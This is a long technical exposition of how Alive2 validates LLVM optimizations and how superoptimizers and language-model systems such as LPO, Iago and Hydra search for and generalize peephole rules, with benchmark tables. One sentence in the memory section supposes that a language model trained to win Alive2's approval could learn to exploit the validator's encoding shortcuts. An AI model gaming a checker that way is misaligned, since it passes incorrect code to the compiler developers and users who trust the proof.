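The explanation so far assumed that a function has one result for each input, but a function that uses undef can have several, because undef may take a different value at each use. To represent this, Alive2 creates a new variable each time the program reads an undef value. Nₛ denotes these variables in the source, and Nₜ denotes those in the target. Both sets also include variables for other free choices, such as the result of `freeze`, an LLVM instruction that turns undef or poison into an arbitrary but fixed value.

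Write X ⊒ Y for "Y refines X". In simplified form, the condition that Alive2 checks is

∀I, O: (∃Nₜ: tgt(I, Nₜ) = O) ⇒ (∃Nₛ: src(I, Nₛ) ⊒ O).

For every input I and every output O, if the target can produce O by some choice of its free values, then the source must have a choice of its own whose result O refines. To search for a counterexample, Alive2 negates the condition:

∃I, Nₜ ∀Nₛ: not (src(I, Nₛ) ⊒ tgt(I, Nₜ)).

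Z3 now has to find an input and a choice in the target that no choice in the source can match. Take 2·y and y + y again, with y undef. If the rewrite turns 2·y into y + y, the source's value is 2u for some u, and the target's value is v + w, with a separate variable for each use of y. Z3 can choose v = 1 and w = 0, which sum to 1. Since 2u is never odd, the rewrite is wrong. In the other direction, Z3 has to find a u for which v + w never equals 2u. No such u exists, because v = w = u always works, so that rewrite is correct.

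The two kinds of choice need different quantifiers. If the source and target had to agree for every combination of choices, a function that returns undef would not refine itself, because one copy could return 0 and the other 1.

The full query also allows for the possibility that LLVM has already optimized the calling function. The target's inputs may therefore be more defined than the source's, and Alive2 requires the outputs to be related in the same way. This lets Alive2 check functions one at a time, because if every function refines its original under this condition, the whole program refines the original program. Preconditions in the query exclude impossible inputs, such as a null pointer for an argument that the source declares to be non-null.

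Alive2 splits the query into smaller ones, which are easier for Z3 to solve and lead to more specific error messages. The first checks that the preconditions are not always false, because any proof would then be vacuous. Each of the others checks one condition for refinement. Three of these conditions go beyond Liao and colleagues' definition: both functions must return on the same inputs, unless the source triggers undefined behaviour; the target may return undef only if the source returns undef or poison; and the target's final memory must refine the source's.

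The "for all" inside the negated query is hard for the solver to handle, so much of Alive2's engineering goes into avoiding it. For instance, to find out whether an expression can take more than one value, Alive2 compares it with a copy in which a constant replaces the undef variables. Lopes and colleagues chose 3 as the constant after trying 0, 1 and 2, because Z3 simplified the arithmetic with those numbers so much that it had trouble matching the copy with the original.

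### Loops

Alive2 copies a loop's body a set number of times and checks the resulting loop-free code, so its validation is bounded. Validators such as Necula's instead look for an equality that holds on every iteration of the loop.

After the last copy of the loop body, the program might still need another iteration. Alive2 redirects the jump that would start that iteration to a special block, called a sink, and adds a precondition that execution never reaches it. If Alive2 makes four copies of the body, the query covers only inputs for which the loop runs at most four times, because longer runs would reach the sink. A target that is wrong only on longer runs therefore passes the check.

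Without the sink, Alive2 would raise false alarms, because the source and target loops may do different amounts of work per iteration. For example, one iteration of a vectorized loop might do the work of 32 original iterations. Four copies of each loop body would then cover four original iterations in the source and 128 in the target. To cover two iterations of the vectorized loop, Alive2 has to unroll the original 64 times. For optimizations that don't change loops, Lopes and colleagues recommend an unrolling bound of at least two, so that the check includes values carried from one iteration to the next.

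Alive2 unrolls nested loops innermost first, which keeps the number of unrolling steps proportional to the number of loops. But when Lopes and colleagues raised the unrolling bound on LLVM's unit tests, running time grew roughly linearly, and Alive2 proved fewer functions correct because more queries ran out of time or memory.

### Memory

Pointers are harder to handle because when a program writes through one, the validator must determine which of the program's other data may have changed. *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how Alive2 does this.

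In one example, a function allocates four bytes at q and stores 42 there. It then calls an unknown function g, which returns a pointer r, writes 37 through r, and returns the value at q. LLVM removes the allocation and makes the function return 42 directly. This is correct only if r cannot point to q's memory. It cannot, because the function never passes q's address to other code, and LLVM's rules do not allow g to create a pointer to that memory by guessing its address.

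Alive2 represents a pointer as a block number and an offset. A block is one allocation, such as a global variable or the result of one call to `malloc`. Accessing memory outside the block is undefined behaviour, so pointer arithmetic cannot turn a valid pointer to one block into a valid pointer to another. Alive2 has already unrolled the loops, so it can count the instructions that may produce a new block, and a few bits are enough for each block number. The first bit is 1 for blocks that the function allocates and 0 for all others. In the example, q gets block 100 and p gets 000. The pointer r may be in block 000 or 001, and block 011 stands for everything else that g can reach.

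Each block has its own array of bytes. The write through r can change only the arrays for blocks 000 and 001, and the read from q uses the array for block 100, which still holds 42. With one array for all of memory, Z3 would have to check whether each write might overlap each later read. Lee and colleagues found that more than 96% of the pointers in their benchmark programs could be classified in advance as local or non-local. Half could point to only one block, and about 80% to at most three, while the median function had between 7 and 13 blocks.

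Alive2 represents an ordinary byte as eight bits of data and eight more that mark which data bits are poison. For a byte that belongs to a stored pointer, it records the whole pointer and the byte's position in it. This lets Alive2 detect when the program reads part of a pointer as an integer, in which case the result is poison.

To compare the final memories, Alive2 matches global variables and other outside blocks by number. Blocks that the functions allocated themselves need a separate mapping, because the optimizer may have reordered the allocations.

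`malloc` needed its own definition. It may return a null pointer when memory runs out, which some C programs check for and others assume won't happen. If the validator assumes that `malloc` always succeeds, an optimizer may delete the checks. If it assumes that `malloc` may fail at any time, a program that writes to new memory without checking has a possible execution with undefined behaviour. The optimizer could then replace the whole program with a call to `exit`, because the query requires only one source execution that allows the target's behaviour, and undefined behaviour allows anything. Lee and colleagues require a target to pass under both assumptions, which rules out both transformations.

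Lee and colleagues' encoding also takes shortcuts. For example, it places a function's own memory blocks in one half of the address space and all others in the other half, which excludes some layouts that could occur on a real machine. They defend the shortcuts by arguing that Alive2 needs to be only as precise as LLVM's own analyses and that the compiler is not malicious. Neither argument necessarily applies to a language model, which may propose rewrites unlike any of LLVM's and, if its training rewards answers that Alive2 accepts, may learn to exploit the shortcuts.

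### Function calls

Alive2 does not examine the bodies of functions that the code under test calls. An unknown function may return anything and change any memory it can reach, so Alive2 uses new variables for the return value, the memory afterwards, and whether the call triggers undefined behaviour. Without further constraints, even an unchanged call would fail the check, because it could return 1 in the source and 2 in the target. Alive2 therefore assumes that if the arguments and memory at the target's call refine those at the source's call, the results of the target's call also refine those of the source's call.

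An optimizer may remove some calls but may not add any. A call in the target that matches none in the source counts as undefined behaviour and makes the check fail. Alive2 also relates calls within the source to each other, since LLVM may replace the second of two identical calls with the result of the first if the called function does not use memory. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of calls, so Alive2 first discards pairs that cannot match.

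LLVM uses facts about standard library functions that this general treatment leaves out. For example, it replaces `printf` with the simpler `puts` when the program prints a constant string, which would look like an invented call. Alive2 needs the same facts about each such function. In 2021, LLVM had some information about 463 library functions, and Alive2 had special treatment for 117. Optimizations that work across functions, such as inlining, are outside Alive2's scope, and running Alive2 on them may produce false counterexamples, according to its README.

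### Verdicts

Alive2 can prove a target correct, show a counterexample, or return an inconclusive verdict. An inconclusive verdict can result from a timeout, an unsupported feature, Z3 running out of memory, or Z3 failing to resolve the quantifiers. Lopes and Regehr list floating-point operations, wide integer divisions and complicated memory accesses as common causes of timeouts. Once Alive2 has unrolled the loops, correctness is decidable in principle, but deciding it can take too long.

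Some unsupported features make the verdict inconclusive only when a counterexample involves them. Alive2 treats an unsupported LLVM built-in operation as a call to an unknown function. A proof under this assumption is valid, because an unknown function could do anything that the real operation does. However, a counterexample might be invalid, because it could depend on behaviour that the real operation never has. If a counterexample involves the unknown operation, Alive2 therefore names the unsupported feature and reports no bug.

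In 2021, Lopes and colleagues compiled five C programs at LLVM's highest standard optimization level and ran Alive2 on every function that a pass, or a batch of passes, had changed. They limited each Z3 call to one minute and one gigabyte of memory.

| Program | Changed pairs | Correct | Incorrect | Timeout | Out of memory | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bzip2 | 2,200 | 333 | 10 | 540 | 195 | 1,125 |
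| gzip | 2,600 | 884 | 4 | 905 | 60 | 754 |
| oggenc | 1,800 | 440 | 4 | 588 | 72 | 663 |
| ph7 | 5,600 | 1,393 | 28 | 1,337 | 35 | 2,755 |
| SQLite | 12,200 | 2,314 | 38 | 2,102 | 100 | 7,543 |

Across the five programs, Alive2 proved about 22% of the changes correct. More than half of the changes used a feature Alive2 doesn't support, and it proved 47% of the rest. Raising the time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%. A compiler that kept only the proved changes would have discarded more than three quarters of LLVM's optimizations in these programs, most of which were presumably correct.

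The "incorrect" verdicts were more reliable. Lopes and colleagues inspected all of them and found that most came from a real error in LLVM, which replaced `select x, y, false` with `and x, y`. If x is false and y is poison, the `select` returns false but the `and` returns poison.

These results reflect a choice by Alive2's developers, who aimed for no false alarms so that LLVM's developers would take each report seriously, and accepted that Alive2 would miss some bugs. CompCert's validators are designed to miss no bugs, even if they raise some false alarms. Anyone who uses Alive2 to screen a language model's output needs that kind of guarantee, but Alive2's developers built it to find bugs.

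### The bugs of 2021

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's unit tests, which included about 36,000 functions for testing IR transformations. The run took about two and a half hours on an eight-core machine and found 121 violations of refinement. Of these, 43 were optimizations that go wrong when a value is undef, 18 introduced a branch on undef or poison, and 17 involved memory. Another 15 were faults in Alive2 itself or tests that were bound to fail under it. Lopes and colleagues reported 47 new bugs, and LLVM's developers had fixed 28 of them by the time the paper appeared.

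LLVM was passing these tests when Alive2 found the bugs. A typical test looks for certain text in the optimized code, such as a shift instruction in place of a division, but doesn't check that the shift gives the same answer. Alive2 ignores the expected text and checks whether the optimized code is a correct replacement for the original.

Some violations came from disagreement about what LLVM IR means. The language manual was vague about how `select` should treat poison. Lopes and colleagues identified at least five possible answers and found that different parts of LLVM used several of them. This inconsistency had caused real programs to miscompile. Their work led to eight patches to the manual, five of which they wrote.

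Lee and colleagues reported 21 new bugs in memory optimizations, 10 of them already fixed. In one case, LLVM shortened a 64-bit copy to 32 bits and lost half the data. They also found an inconsistency between LLVM and its manual. According to the manual, passing a null pointer to an argument marked `nonnull` was undefined behaviour, but LLVM was adding the mark to pointers that might be poison. LLVM's developers agreed to treat a violation as poison instead.

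### Alive2 in code review

Alive2 has since become part of LLVM's review of new peephole optimizations. Under LLVM's *InstCombine contributor guide*, contributors should include one or more Alive2 proofs in the description of every proposed change. The contributor writes the original code as a function `@src` and the rewritten code as a function `@tgt`, and links to the result on Alive2's website.

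A proof should be as general as possible. Suppose a contributor wants to replace the signed comparison X / C < X with X > 0. A proof for C = 123 would not show whether the rule holds for other constants, so the guide tells contributors to make C an argument of both functions. The proof then fails, because the rule is wrong for C = 1. The contributor must add the precondition C ≠ 1, and the optimization must check for it. This restores some of the generality of Alive's rules, but each proof still covers only one integer width.

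Preconditions are easy to get wrong, even in the guide. In its April 2025 version, the sample precondition for "x is a power of two" counts the one-bits in x but then compares x, instead of the count, with 1. A contributor who copied it would prove the rule only for x = 1.

If a proof times out, the guide suggests using narrower integers or an option that makes Alive2 assume no argument is undef. This option can hide bugs, but the guide considers it usually acceptable if the rewrite doesn't use any value more often than the original code did. If nothing helps, the guide asks contributors to submit the unfinished proof anyway, and reviewers judge the rewrite with that partial evidence.

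In a 2024 review thread, csstormq, in *[llvm] [InstCombine] Preserve the nsw flag*, answered a reviewer who had asked for a proof and linked to an Alive2 result showing that the change was incorrect. In 2025, Popov, in *[llvm] [InstCombine] Add optimization to combine adds through zext nneg*, noticed that a contributor's proof compared two identical functions, which will always pass. He wrote out the actual preconditions, found with Alive2 that they were wrong, and supplied a variant that worked. A failed check can also mislead. Zheng (2026), in *[llvm] [InstCombine] Fold ((X + AddC) & Mask) ^ Mask*, could not get LLVM to produce the target function that Alive2 had rejected over an `nsw` flag, and concluded that the patch was fine and the proof had left out some context.

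Accepted changes often keep the link in their commit message, as LLVM's *[InstCombine] Fold icmp with clamp into unsigned bound check* did in 2025. That change takes a test that clamps X to a range and compares the result with X, and replaces it with a single unsigned comparison. Alive2's developers also run the tool every day on all of LLVM's tests for IR transformations, according to the README.

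## Can language models find optimizations that LLVM misses?

Alive2 can check a peephole optimization, but someone has to think of it first. LLVM's developers often get their ideas from users who report wasteful instruction sequences in compiled code. Superoptimizers automate the search for new optimizations, and by 2025 researchers were using language models for it too.

### How superoptimizers search

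The first superoptimizer, which Massalin described in 1987, tried instruction sequences from shortest to longest until one matched the original on a set of tests. It reached sequences of 12 instructions, but only when limited to 10 to 15 kinds of instruction.

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up on trying everything. Their superoptimizer, STOKE, starts from a piece of x86-64 machine code and changes it at random, over and over. Each version has a cost:

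cost = error + estimated running time.

To measure the error, STOKE runs the new version on test inputs and counts the output bits that differ from the original's. It always keeps a change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by d, STOKE keeps it with probability e^(−βd), where β is a constant. With β = 0.1, for example, a change that raises the cost by 10 has about a 37% chance of being kept. Keeping some changes that raise the cost lets the search pass through incorrect programs on its way to a better correct one.

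The validator could handle fewer than 100 candidates a second, far too few for such a search, so STOKE sends it only the most promising ones. In one experiment, STOKE started from unoptimized code for a multiplication routine in the OpenSSL cryptography library and found a version 1.6 times faster than GCC's. GCC's code built a 128-bit product from four multiplications, while STOKE's computed it with a single processor instruction. STOKE cannot handle loops.

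Souper, which works on LLVM IR, leaves more of the search to an SMT solver. Suppose it needs a constant c such that x·c can replace x + x. The solver first finds a c that works for one input, say x = 0. Every c works for that input, so the solver may return 7. A second query looks for an input on which 7 is wrong and finds x = 1, where the answer should be 2. The next c has to work for both inputs, so it must be 2, and the second query then finds no counterexample. Souper uses the same loop to choose the instructions and the connections between them. *PrediPrune* (2025) describes Souper's enumerative mode, in which Souper generates up to several hundred candidates and the solver checks them one by one.

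*Souper* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that covers 51 instructions, all on single integers. When the tool traces a computation backwards, it has to stop at any load from memory, floating-point operation or vector instruction.

*Minotaur* (Liu, Mada and Regehr, 2023) extended the search to vectors and floating-point numbers. It extracts small loop-free pieces of a function and looks for a faster version of each. It enumerates combinations of instructions but leaves the constants blank, because trying every 64-bit constant would take 2^64 checks. A modified Alive2 then searches for constants that make the candidate correct. Liu and colleagues also added 165 x86-64 vector operations to Alive2.

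In one loop of the compression program gzip, LLVM's code reversed a vector of 32 bytes, compared each byte with a full stop, and then reversed the vector of results. Minotaur removed both reversals. But it can't generate loads or address calculations, and its search made the first build of the SPEC CPU 2017 benchmarks take 2,337 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for ordinary Clang. Later builds, which reused the stored search results, took only 3% longer than Clang's.

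### Putting a language model in the loop

A language model doesn't need a separate search procedure for each kind of instruction, and it can guess a few plausible candidates instead of enumerating thousands. In *So you want to serialize some DER?*, Gaynor tried this by hand on a single function. Claude proposed better LLVM IR than the compiler's, Alive2 confirmed that the replacement was correct, and Gaynor reported the missed optimization to LLVM. Willison (2025), in *llvm*, adds that Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, the maker of Claude, then submitted a patch written with Claude Code.

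Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Missed Peephole Optimizations*, automated the search. Their system, LPO, looks for waste in programs that LLVM has already optimized. It scans each basic block backward and collects sequences of instructions that depend on one another. It then wraps each sequence in a small function whose arguments are the values the sequence uses but does not compute.

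LPO then runs LLVM on this function and drops the function if LLVM can now improve it. For instance, LLVM may have been unable to combine two instructions in the original program only because other code there also used an intermediate result. LPO also removes duplicates, so the model receives each sequence only once.

The model receives the function and a request for the best equivalent. Its output goes through `opt`, LLVM's optimizer, which reports syntax errors, brings the code into LLVM's preferred form, and may improve it further.

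LPO then filters the candidates by instruction count and estimated cycle count. It gets the cycle estimate from `llvm-mca`, which uses LLVM's tables of instruction timings to estimate how long a piece of machine code takes on a given processor, without running the code. A candidate passes if it has fewer instructions or needs fewer cycles. It also passes if both numbers are unchanged but the code is different, since a different form might allow some other optimization. LPO runs this filter before Alive2 because the filter takes less computation.

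Alive2 then checks the remaining candidates. If it finds a counterexample, or if `opt` found a syntax error earlier, LPO sends the counterexample or error message back to the model for one more attempt. LPO does not retry candidates that fail the cost filter. It saves only what Alive2 has proved correct, and a person reviews the results before reporting any to LLVM. Each sequence comes from a single basic block and so contains no loops, which means Alive2's limit on loop iterations does not weaken the proof.

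### The clamp example

One of Xu and colleagues' examples begins with a Rust function that converts 32-bit integers to bytes. Negative numbers become 0, and numbers above 255 become 255. For a single number, LLVM's code amounts to this:

```
%neg = icmp slt i32 %x, 0
%min = call i32 @llvm.umin.i32(i32 %x, i32 255)
%low = trunc nuw i32 %min to i8
%r = select i1 %neg, i8 0, i8 %low
```

The first instruction tests whether x is negative. The second takes the smaller of x and 255, treating both as unsigned, the third shortens the result to 8 bits, and the last returns 0 if x was negative. The better version raises negative numbers to 0 at the start, so it needs neither the test nor the choice at the end:

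```
%max = call i32 @llvm.smax.i32(i32 %x, i32 0)
%min = call i32 @llvm.umin.i32(i32 %max, i32 255)
%r = trunc nuw i32 %min to i8
```

| x | Source: unsigned minimum of x and 255 | Source: result | Target: signed maximum of x and 0 | Target: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 300 | 255 | 255 | 300 | 255 |

The unsigned minimum for −5 is 255 because its 32 bits, read as an unsigned number, are 4,294,967,291. The source computes this value and then discards it. The `nuw` flag on the last step would produce poison if the number did not fit in 8 bits, but it always fits in both versions.

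LLVM had vectorized the loop in the compiled program, so the sequence that LPO extracted worked on four numbers at once. The model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from January 2025. Its first attempt took the right approach but wrote `smax` as an instruction, when in LLVM IR it is a built-in function that the program has to call. `opt` rejected the code with the message "expected instruction opcode", and the model's second attempt used proper calls. This version had one instruction fewer than the original, and Alive2 proved it correct. Souper could not have found it, because it does not support the unsigned minimum.

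### Twenty-five known cases

To measure how much LPO can find, Xu and colleagues collected 25 missed InstCombine optimizations from LLVM's issue tracker. All were reported after August 2024, the latest training cut-off among the six models tested, so no model could have memorized the answers. LPO received the inefficient function from each report, which made the task easier than finding that function in a large program. Xu and colleagues ran each case five times with each model, then repeated the runs without the second attempt.

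| Model | Average found per round, one attempt | Average, with feedback | Found at least once, one attempt | At least once, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.2 | 7.0 | 6 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.8 | 7.4 | 7 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 7 | 12 |
| o4-mini | 10.0 | 14.2 | 14 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 10.4 | 15.6 | 14 | 21 |

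The best model found 21 of the 25 optimizations in at least one of its five rounds. All six models together found 22, which is the figure often quoted. Souper found 3 in its default mode, which adds no new instructions, and 14 when it could enumerate up to three. It found 15 across all its settings. Minotaur found 3.

A single round with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking found about as many optimizations as all of Souper's settings combined. LPO's clear advantage came from repeated runs and from instructions that Souper does not support. Together, the models found every optimization that Souper found, plus seven of the ten that Souper missed.

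The two reasoning models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, did about twice as well as the others. The newest models in the test date from April 2025, so current models could probably find more optimizations than these did.

Feedback helped every model, and GPT-4.1 had the largest relative gain. But the experiment does not show which part of the feedback helped. Models without feedback had only one attempt, and a second might have succeeded even without an error message. The feedback also combined syntax errors, which are easy to act on, with counterexamples, which require the model to work out why its idea fails.

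Mukherjee and Regehr (2025) also combined a language model with Alive2 in *Iago*, and their results suggest that the counterexamples may have contributed little. They found that returning parser errors was useful, but returning counterexamples did "not work, at all". Asking again worked somewhat better. They instead kept the structure of a wrong answer, removed details such as its constants, and had a solver fill in the blanks, much as Souper and Minotaur do. If the model proposes x + 42 where x + 2 would be right, the solver can correct the constant without another call to the model.

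Iago found 7.4% fewer optimizations than Souper, but 35.7% of those it found were new. Mukherjee and Regehr therefore present the two as complementary. Souper searches a small space thoroughly, while the model can find longer and more complex rewrites but is not guaranteed to find one that exists.

### Searching real programs

Xu and colleagues also looked for optimizations that nobody had reported. They extracted instruction sequences from popular C, C++ and Rust projects, including Linux, OpenSSL and the JavaScript runtime Node. Removing about 8.7 million duplicates left more than 800,000 different sequences. They ran LPO on and off for eleven months, mostly with Llama 3.3 on their own server, even though that model had found only 7 of the 25 known cases.

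LPO found 62 missed optimizations that were reported to LLVM. LLVM developers fixed 13 and confirmed another 28. Four were duplicates, and 14 were still waiting for confirmation. Of the 62, Souper could find 20 with enumeration, and Minotaur could find 13. LPO also exposed a bug in Alive2.

One of the missed optimizations found was in a function that loaded two neighbouring 16-bit values from memory and joined them into one 32-bit value, which a single 32-bit load can do. The original program had loaded two 8-bit values and one 16-bit value. LLVM merged the two 8-bit loads but could not merge the result with the 16-bit load, because it didn't support combining loads of different sizes. Souper and Minotaur could not find this optimization because neither can generate loads.

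In another case, the code replaced a floating-point number with 0 if it was NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0) and then tested whether the resulting value equalled 1. The replacement is unnecessary because neither 0 nor NaN equals 1. Souper does not support floating-point numbers, and Minotaur crashed on this function.

LLVM's developers declined three of the reported optimizations, although Alive2 had proved all three correct. LLVM's back end already performed one of them later, during translation to machine code. Another would have prevented more valuable optimizations, and the third was too specific to one application.

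Xu and colleagues compared the speed of LPO and Souper on 5,000 of the sequences, with a limit of 20 minutes for each. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as well as Llama 3.3 in this comparison.

| Tool | Average seconds per sequence | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| LPO with Llama 3.3, run locally | 26.2 | 0 |
| LPO with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.7 | 0 |
| Souper, no new instructions | 2.8 | 0 |
| Souper, up to 1 new instruction | 37.2 | 80 |
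| Souper, up to 2 | 144.4 | 412 |
| Souper, up to 3 | 183.7 | 616 |

The Gemini run cost about $5.40, or a tenth of a cent per sequence. At that price, a pass over all 800,000 sequences would cost less than $900. Souper's running time grows steeply with the number of new instructions, because each one multiplies the number of possible combinations.

An accepted report provides only an example, which someone has to turn into a general rule before LLVM can use it. The tool Hydra and *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) try to automate this step.

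### Correct rewrites that don't pay

The fixes prompted by LPO's reports have had little measurable effect on how fast programs run. Xu and colleagues chose the nine patches most likely to make a difference and tested each one separately on SPEC CPU2017 Integer, a standard set of benchmark programs. None produced a significant speedup, and all the differences were within 2%, which measurement noise could explain.

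This result may have more to do with LLVM than with LPO. Xu and colleagues also compared versions of LLVM from December 2024 and December 2025, and again found no significant difference. A single peephole rule is unlikely to make a measurable difference on these benchmarks if a year of work by all of LLVM's developers did not.

One patch changed more than 3,000 IR files from 93 real projects, another changed 2,476 files from 68 projects, and a third changed only six files. Where Xu and colleagues could measure the effect on compilation time, it was at most 0.05% in either direction. LLVM's maintainers look at both kinds of evidence before they accept a patch, so the 13 fixes had passed a test of usefulness, but that test doesn't measure how fast the compiled programs run.

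Minotaur sped up SPEC CPU 2017 by 1.5% on an Intel processor and 1.2% on an AMD one. The Intel speedup came from 2,683 rewrites found specifically in these programs, whereas a rule in LLVM has to be useful enough across everyone's code to justify including it.

Some correct optimizations make programs slower. When Sasnauskas and colleagues built Clang with Souper's optimizations, it became 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower. Souper had only replaced variables with constants, which should never slow a program down, and they could not explain the result. When Liu and colleagues compiled the image library libYUV with Minotaur for an Intel processor, 2,312 of its test programs ran faster and 148 ran slower. They attribute the slowdowns to the way Minotaur evaluates each rewrite without considering how it interacts with the others.

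An estimate from `llvm-mca` has the same limitation, because it covers only the short piece of code it is given. It also isn't obvious which number to use. Liu and colleagues tried the tool's cycle counts but found that speed was better predicted by the number of micro-operations, the smaller steps that an x86-64 processor breaks instructions into. LPO uses cycle counts. The choice matters less for a filter that only has to remove hopeless candidates than for a compiler that applies every rewrite the estimate favours.

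Whether a rewrite is an optimization can also depend on the processor. One of Iago's rewrites replaces 31 − x with x XOR 31. The two are equal for x from 0 to 31, because 31 is 11111 in binary and subtracting x from it flips x's lowest five bits. For larger x, the original subtraction, marked `nuw`, returns poison, so the replacement is correct for every x. The rewrite saves an instruction on RISC-V, which can XOR a register with a constant directly but must put 31 in a register before subtracting from it. On x86-64, both versions take two instructions.

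A new rule also has to work with the rest of InstCombine. LLVM deliberately rewrites equivalent expressions into one preferred form so that later rules have to recognize only that form. A new rule that rewrites expressions out of that form may be correct but still harmful. Mukherjee and Regehr give the example of a rule that takes a one-bit value b and replaces "flip b, then widen it" with "widen b, then subtract it from 1". If LLVM already has a rule for the reverse direction, the two will keep undoing each other and the compiler will never finish.

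A model can also return an optimization that passes the validator but misses a better one. In another of Mukherjee and Regehr's examples, the surrounding code guarantees that x equals y, so the expression (x & ~y) == 0 is always true and the best replacement is the constant "true". The model returned x == y, which is correct and shorter than the original but still makes the program perform an unnecessary comparison.

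Even a rewrite that saves time may be too rare to be worth adding, since every rule makes the compiler larger and gives it more patterns to look for. InstCombine grew from about 36,000 lines of code in LLVM 12 to more than 50,000 in LLVM 22. *MetaphIR* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a search engine that counts how often a proposed rule would apply in 4.8 million functions from real projects. One recent LLVM patch rewrites (a / b) / c as a / (b·c) for unsigned integers if b·c cannot overflow, replacing a slow division with a fast multiplication. For this rule, the search took 0.63 seconds and found 18 functions where it applies.

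Before this, developers could search by the shape of the code alone, which would also count double divisions where the product might overflow. Or they could implement the rule and recompile the collection, which took a median of 47 minutes per attempt. Benchmarks for language models have also started to consider usefulness. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026), for example, evaluates agents' InstCombine patches for correctness and profitability.

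Larger gains may require information that LLVM IR does not contain. In *Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on C and C++ programs with context such as callers, tests and documentation. A model might infer from these that two memory regions never overlap, or that an array is always sorted, and rewrite the program accordingly. The models had one attempt and received no feedback.

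The strongest model's code was correct in 94.8% of its responses and at least 5% faster than the best compiled version of the original in 83.3%. The share that met this speed threshold was 67.0% on the 20 cases taken from real scientific software. These speedups are much larger than those peephole rules have produced, but Jiang and colleagues had selected programs they already knew could be improved by at least 5%. The numbers therefore do not show how often ordinary code can be improved this much.

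Jiang and colleagues checked correctness with tests and with checks written for each case, so they could have missed a mistake on an untested input. Alive2 could not simply have replaced these methods, because it compares two functions without considering their callers. It would reject a function that is right only when two regions of memory don't overlap, since that function does not refine one that is right in every case. The model would have to add a test for overlap and keep the original code for when the regions overlap, or somebody would have to prove that no caller ever passes overlapping regions.

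## Does a checked example make a correct compiler rule?

When LPO reports a missed optimization, Alive2 has proved the optimization correct only for one pair of code fragments, with particular constants and integer widths. The proof doesn't cover the general rule that a developer derives from the pair, or the C++ code that applies the rule in LLVM.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* gives this example, in which ⊕ is exclusive or and & is bitwise "and":

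((x ⊕ 173) & 94) ⊕ 57 ⇒ (x & 94) ⊕ 53

The right side needs one operation fewer. If x has 8 bits, Alive2 can prove the pair correct for all 256 values of x. But few programs combine exactly these constants, so a compiler would hardly ever use the pair in this form. The general rule is

((x ⊕ C₁) & C₂) ⊕ C₃ ⇒ (x & C₂) ⊕ C₄, if C₄ = (C₁ & C₂) ⊕ C₃.

The rule holds because "and" distributes over exclusive or, so (x ⊕ C₁) & C₂ equals (x & C₂) ⊕ (C₁ & C₂). In the example, 173 & 94 is 12, and 12 ⊕ 57 is 53. At 8 bits, the rule covers nearly 17 million combinations of C₁, C₂ and C₃.

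The original pair also fits incorrect rules. Someone might infer that C₄ = C₃ − 4 because 53 is 57 − 4. But if C₃ is 0 and the other two constants stay the same, the correct C₄ is 12, not −4. A rule therefore needs its own proof, which is why LLVM's contributor guide asks for proofs with generic constants. The C++ implementation of a correct rule can still be wrong, for instance if it omits the precondition check. The instance (one pair of fragments), the rule, and the implementation therefore all need to be verified.

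### How Hydra generalizes an example

Mukherjee and Regehr (2024), in *Hydra*, describe a tool that gets from the instance to the rule by program synthesis, a search for formulas that meet a specification. They had watched compiler developers do this by hand for more than a decade and considered it particularly error-prone. Their introductory example starts from a 64-bit multiplication by 2048, which a left shift can replace:

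| Step | Rewrite | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 64 bits | (y − 42) · 2048 ⇒ (y − 42) << 11, if y ≠ 0 | yes |
| Remove irrelevant parts | z · 2048 ⇒ z << 11 | yes |
| Narrow to 4 bits | z · 2 ⇒ z << 1 | yes |
| Replace the constants | z · C ⇒ z << D | no |
| Find a formula for D | z · C ⇒ z << log₂(C) | no |
| Find a precondition | the same, if C is a power of two | yes |
| Try the other widths | the same, with no fixed width | yes |

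Hydra narrows the integers because solvers are much faster on narrow ones. For a similar rule about remainders, reducing the width from 64 bits to 8 made the queries about fifty times faster.

To find the formula for D, Hydra first looks for expressions that give the right answer for the original constants. Many wrong expressions also do, such as C₃ − 4 above, so Alive2 must then check each candidate for all values. Hydra searches for a precondition in a similar way. A candidate must be true for the original constants and false for a few counterexamples from the solver, and only candidates that meet both conditions get a full check.

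Some preconditions concern variables. The expression x | 3 sets the lowest two bits of x, so it can be replaced with x if those bits are always already set. LLVM already runs analyses that establish such facts, and Hydra can use their results in its formulas. The general rule replaces x | C with x if LLVM's analyses establish that every bit set in C is also set in x.

A rewrite that is correct at one integer width can be wrong at another. LLVM replaces x·y with x & y for one-bit integers, where the two are equal. With two bits, 3·3 is 9, which wraps to 1, while 3 & 3 is 3. Other rewrites depend on the width only because their preconditions contain a specific number. Shifting a 32-bit integer left by 10 and then by 14 is the same as shifting it left by 24. The obvious precondition for generalizing this to shifts by C₁ and then C₂ is C₁ + C₂ < 32, since LLVM returns poison when a shift amount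 reaches the width. Hydra can instead write C₁ + C₂ < W, where W is the width, so the rule works for integers of any size.

Hydra then runs Alive2 at every possible width up to 64 bits. This can take a very long time if a rule changes an integer's width. An expression that shortens an integer and then extends it has 124,992 possible combinations of widths. For such rules, Hydra can check only widths that are powers of two, and it then adds that restriction to the rule's precondition.

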